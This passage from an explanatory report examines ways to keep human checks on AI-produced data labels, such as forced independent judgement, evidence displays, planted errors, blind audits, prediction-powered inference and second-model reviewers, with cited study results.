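Across all the meals, people were right about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). They must therefore have done slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, by about five percentage points on a rough calculation. At those rates, forcing improves the labels only if the model is wrong on more than about a fifth of items. With a model that is wrong on 5%, forcing would lower accuracy by almost four points. The five-point loss could be chance, but sceptical reviewers in the emissions experiment faced the same trade-off. The three forcing designs did about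 equally well, so the experiment doesn't favour labelling first.

According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the differences were small. On five-point scales, workers rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, and their trust at 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Workers found the forcing designs more complex, but they liked working without AI least. The session took about 15 minutes, so dislike may be a bigger obstacle in a job that lasts months.

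Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a trial in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients with the help of AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from those recommendations, most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

In labelling, the main drawback of hiding a model's answers from annotators is that the work takes longer. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a small exercise in which two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 pieces of text, and then labelled without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. Two annotators are too few to show how much the model's labels had influenced them.

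In the multilingual project *WhoSaidIt*, people labelled over 10,000 items before seeing the model's answers. An expert then reviewed a subset made up mainly of disagreements. This saves expert time, but it leaves in place any error that the annotator and the model both made.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A tool can also show people what the model found but hide its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Crowd workers judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI rater did the same task by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for their majority vote.

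The researchers then showed different parts of the AI's work to separate groups of about 72 people. They analysed the 280 sentences on which the AI was least sure, where people did better than the AI. Individual accuracy reliably improved only when people saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. It rose from 69.3% to 73.3%.

Workers who saw the evidence but not the AI's verdict did better when that verdict was right (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%). The unaided figures don't quite fit the 69.3% average, so the gain when the AI was right may have been closer to five points than eight. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Showing workers two AI arguments for opposite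 verdicts made no difference, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

Evidence probably helps most when checking it is easier than doing the task from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was true. A tool for checking emissions figures, for example, could highlight the cell that a figure came from. But for the commuter's message about dropped calls, the only evidence is the message itself, which the labeller has to read anyway. For this reason, He and colleagues expected explanations to be of limited use for most text labelling.

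The benefit of showing workers the evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided workers labelled 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Showing workers everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, now made them less accurate than working alone. A project that tests its tool on new labellers would need to test it again once they have experience.

### Sending doubtful items to people

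Jain and colleagues also tested whether people should rate only the doubtful sentences. They ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When people rated the sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. With evidence and a majority vote, accuracy reached 91.3%.

These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences. Some of the last two points probably came from practice, because the evidence-assisted ratings came later, from a pool that included earlier participants. Practised workers without any help later brought the overall figure to 90.3%.

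People needed roughly 100 hours to give five or six ratings to each of the 280 sentences, at the observed pace of about 15 ratings an hour. Their work removed almost 70 errors, or about one every hour and a half. That much work could be worthwhile for a test set that a company will use for years.

This method doesn't catch errors that the AI makes confidently. The AI made about 236 mistakes, 111 of them in the 280 doubtful sentences and 125 in the 1,638 that it labelled alone. Even with the best human help, about three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person checked. Sending more sentences to unaided people didn't solve this, because with a cut-off above about 74% the combination was no better than the AI alone.

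A separate verifier may be better than the model's own confidence at identifying labels that people should check. Wang, Kim and colleagues presented such a system in 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. As *It's Not Just Labeling* (2025) describes it, a language model labels the items and explains its choices, a verifier assesses each label, and people relabel those it flags as likely to be wrong. According to *ACT as Human* (2025), systems of this kind differ mainly in their verifiers. Some use scores from another language model, and others train a smaller classifier on human labels.

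A trained verifier can learn that the model is often wrong about coverage questions, for example, even when the model is confident, but it needs examples of those mistakes. If one message in 2,000 describes a bulging phone, a random training set of 500 messages has only a 22% chance of containing one. The verifier could therefore catch common high-confidence errors but miss the rare ones that worry a safety team most.

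### Why people miss rare errors

People who review a model that is nearly always right see few mistakes and become more likely to miss each one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of bags. In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the share people missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger increases in the evidence needed, so the average increase may be too high, but the direction was consistent.

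Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of wrong labels and objects to 10% of right ones. If she becomes more reluctant to object but judges labels just as well, then under a standard model of such decisions she might miss 32% of the wrong labels and object to 2% of the right ones. In 1,000 messages with 20 wrong labels, her total mistakes would fall from 100 to about 25. Her reluctance is reasonable if both kinds of mistake matter equally, but dangerous if missing a battery hazard matters far more than making a needless correction.

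People may also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. This matters most for long items with missing labels, such as pre-filled clinical notes.

### Planting errors on purpose

One remedy is to add known errors so that reviewers encounter errors more often. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports project pictures of weapons and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. This gives screeners frequent feedback and lets managers measure their performance. A labelling tool could similarly show reviewers a wrong label as the model's suggestion for messages whose correct label is known, then remove those messages from the results. Crowdwork projects already include items with known labels to find workers who need retraining.

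In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the Ts in the other 250, and false alarms stayed rare.

In a second experiment, students looked for two letters, T and O. When all the planted targets were one letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain this. Planting obvious mislabels, such as "Recharge SIM" on a complaint, might therefore not help people catch errors between "Network Complaints" and "Coverage Area Inquiry".

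Companies can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer catches 60 of 80 planted errors, her catch rate is about 75%. If she also corrects 15 real errors, there were probably about 20, and five remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. In the emissions experiment, workers caught 82% of mistyped digits but only 31% of rule-breaking figures. Suppose a company planted mistyped digits in data that contained 100 rule-breaking figures. At those rates, its reviewers would correct 31 of the rule-breaking figures, and the company would conclude that about seven remained instead of 69.

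Adding 80 planted errors to 1,000 messages, at 18 seconds each, adds only about 24 minutes to five hours of normal work. If the model is wrong on 2% of the messages, the planted errors would raise the share of wrong labels the reviewer sees from 2% to about 9%. Becker and colleagues used a higher rate, raising the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, so a lower rate may help less.

Two other findings are reasons for caution. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments with seven remedies. Only one, bursts of frequent targets, improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. None of these studies involved people checking a model's labels.

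### Blind audits in practice

A blind audit can catch errors in labels that reviewers never see, because it samples those labels too. Ideally, the project mixes the sampled messages in with people's ordinary work so that people don't treat the samples differently. When someone disagrees with the model, another person chooses between the two labels without knowing which is the model's.

Judging by the scores Schroeder and colleagues measured for GPT-4, auditors who see a model's suggestions could approve it when auditors who don't see them would reject it.

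The blind audit of MEDLINE's automatic headings had no human-indexed articles for comparison. A labelling project could avoid this by including some human-labelled items in the sample.

Auditing 300 messages at 18 seconds each takes an hour and a half, or three hours if two people check each message. Reviewing 10,000 messages at the same rate takes 50 hours. However, the audit corrects only the errors in its sample, so the project still has to decide what to do about the rest.

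### Correcting the total instead of the labels

A project that needs only a total or an average can use the audit to correct the model's figure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a general method for this, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

Suppose the telephone company wants to know what share of its messages are complaints. A model labels 10,000 messages and marks 26% as complaints. People then label another 400 randomly chosen messages without seeing the model's answers, and the model labels those too.

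In the sample, the model marks 100 messages as complaints (25%) and people mark 80 (20%), so the model's figure is five points too high on average. The company subtracts this from the 26% and gets a corrected estimate of 21%.

The margin of error depends on how much the model's mistakes vary. If the model wrongly marked 24 messages in the sample as complaints and missed four real ones, the 95% margin would be about 2.7 points either way. Using only the 400 human labels, the company would estimate 20%, with a margin of 3.9 points. It would need about 850 human labels to match the precision of the combined method. A model that makes many mistakes saves less work and can make the simplest version of the method less precise than the human labels alone.

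A comparison between groups needs a separate correction for each group. In the earlier example, 20% of both city and rural messages were complaints, but the model labelled only 18% of city messages and 14% of rural ones as complaints. Adding the average error of four points to both gives 22% and 18%, so the false difference remains. Separate samples would show errors of about two points for city messages and six for rural ones, and adding these brings both figures back to about 20%.

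The method treats the human labels as correct. If the people in the example had seen the model's labels and accepted half of its mistakes, they would have found an error of only 2.5 points and reported that 23.5% were complaints.

Baumann and colleagues tested several corrections for model-labelled data and found them largely ineffective at preventing wrong conclusions, because they reduced false findings but missed more real ones.

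The method also cannot correct individual labels. The company would know that roughly 21% of its messages were complaints, but not which labels were wrong. A mislabelled report of a stolen phone would stay mislabelled, and a model trained on the labels would still learn the mistakes.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can check every label cheaply. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) compares designs in which a model reviews its own labels with designs in which a different model reviews them. The reviewing model is given the first label and either keeps or rejects it, which exposes it to the same kind of anchoring that affects people.

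*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested how seeing an earlier label affects GPT-4.1's ability to correct errors. It used 441 messaging campaigns that people had labelled as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when it could not see the earlier label, but only 25 when the prompt included it and described the task as a revision. The abstract describes this fall as blocking 48% of error corrections.

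The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a false earlier label for each of the 219 campaigns that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these correctly without an earlier label, and it switched to the false label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%). This shows how much harm a wrong earlier label can do, but it doesn't predict what would happen in ordinary use, where the earlier labels on such campaigns would be right.

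GPT-4.1 was a poor reviewer even when it couldn't see the classifier's labels. Hiding them prevented anchoring, but GPT-4.1 still gave 146 of the 222 misclassified campaigns the same wrong label as the classifier. Across all 441 campaigns, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 and the classifier on 219, so replacing the classifier's labels with GPT-4.1's would not have improved accuracy.

A warning to ignore the earlier information partly helped. With the warning, only seven of 163 right answers changed to the false label, and overall accuracy on those campaigns no longer fell. Among the misclassified campaigns, the correction rate still fell from 30% to 23%. In a separate test on scoring a summary, the warning did not reduce the bias. Leaving the earlier label out of the prompt is simpler. GPT-4.1 is an old model by 2026, and newer ones may react differently.

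Several models together can find more errors than one model alone. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had frontier models and two commercial tools review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, so the combined reviewers may also have raised many objections to correct text.

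### Taking the work back

To decide whether to take labelling back from a model, a project needs evidence about the labels that people no longer see. Suppose the telephone company audits 300 delegated labels a month without showing the auditors the model's answers. It finds six errors in January and 24 in April, after launching a new tariff. If the model had not got worse, a rise that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The company could return the tariff messages to human labellers and leave the rest with the model. The same audit supplies the human labels that prediction-powered inference uses to correct estimates based on the model's labels. If that correction grows, the company has another reason to step in.

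If reviewers used to catch 75% of planted errors and now catch 40%, a company can no longer count on review to protect its dataset. That drop is a reason to change how people check labels or to have them label from scratch, but it provides no information about labels that nobody reviews.

Forced judgement and evidence-based help can improve the labels that people still handle, and may slow the handover of labelling to the system by keeping people involved. They can't show that an earlier handover was a mistake, and they could speed up the next one if managers see review taking longer and decide to do less of it.

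When doubtful messages are sent to people, a sudden increase in them suggests that something has changed, but there will be no increase if the model confidently mislabels the new tariff messages. Disagreement between two models is a good reason to order an audit, though a planned audit is still worthwhile when they agree.

Somebody also has to act on the audit results. About a third of the people surveyed by Islam and colleagues said they would trust the output unchecked, despite mandatory checkpoints. A company could set an error limit before the handover and have the tool return a category of messages to people whenever an audit finds errors above that limit. It would need to keep enough trained labellers to handle them. None of these trials tested such a rule, or followed an organisation after a bad audit to see whether it reversed the handover.
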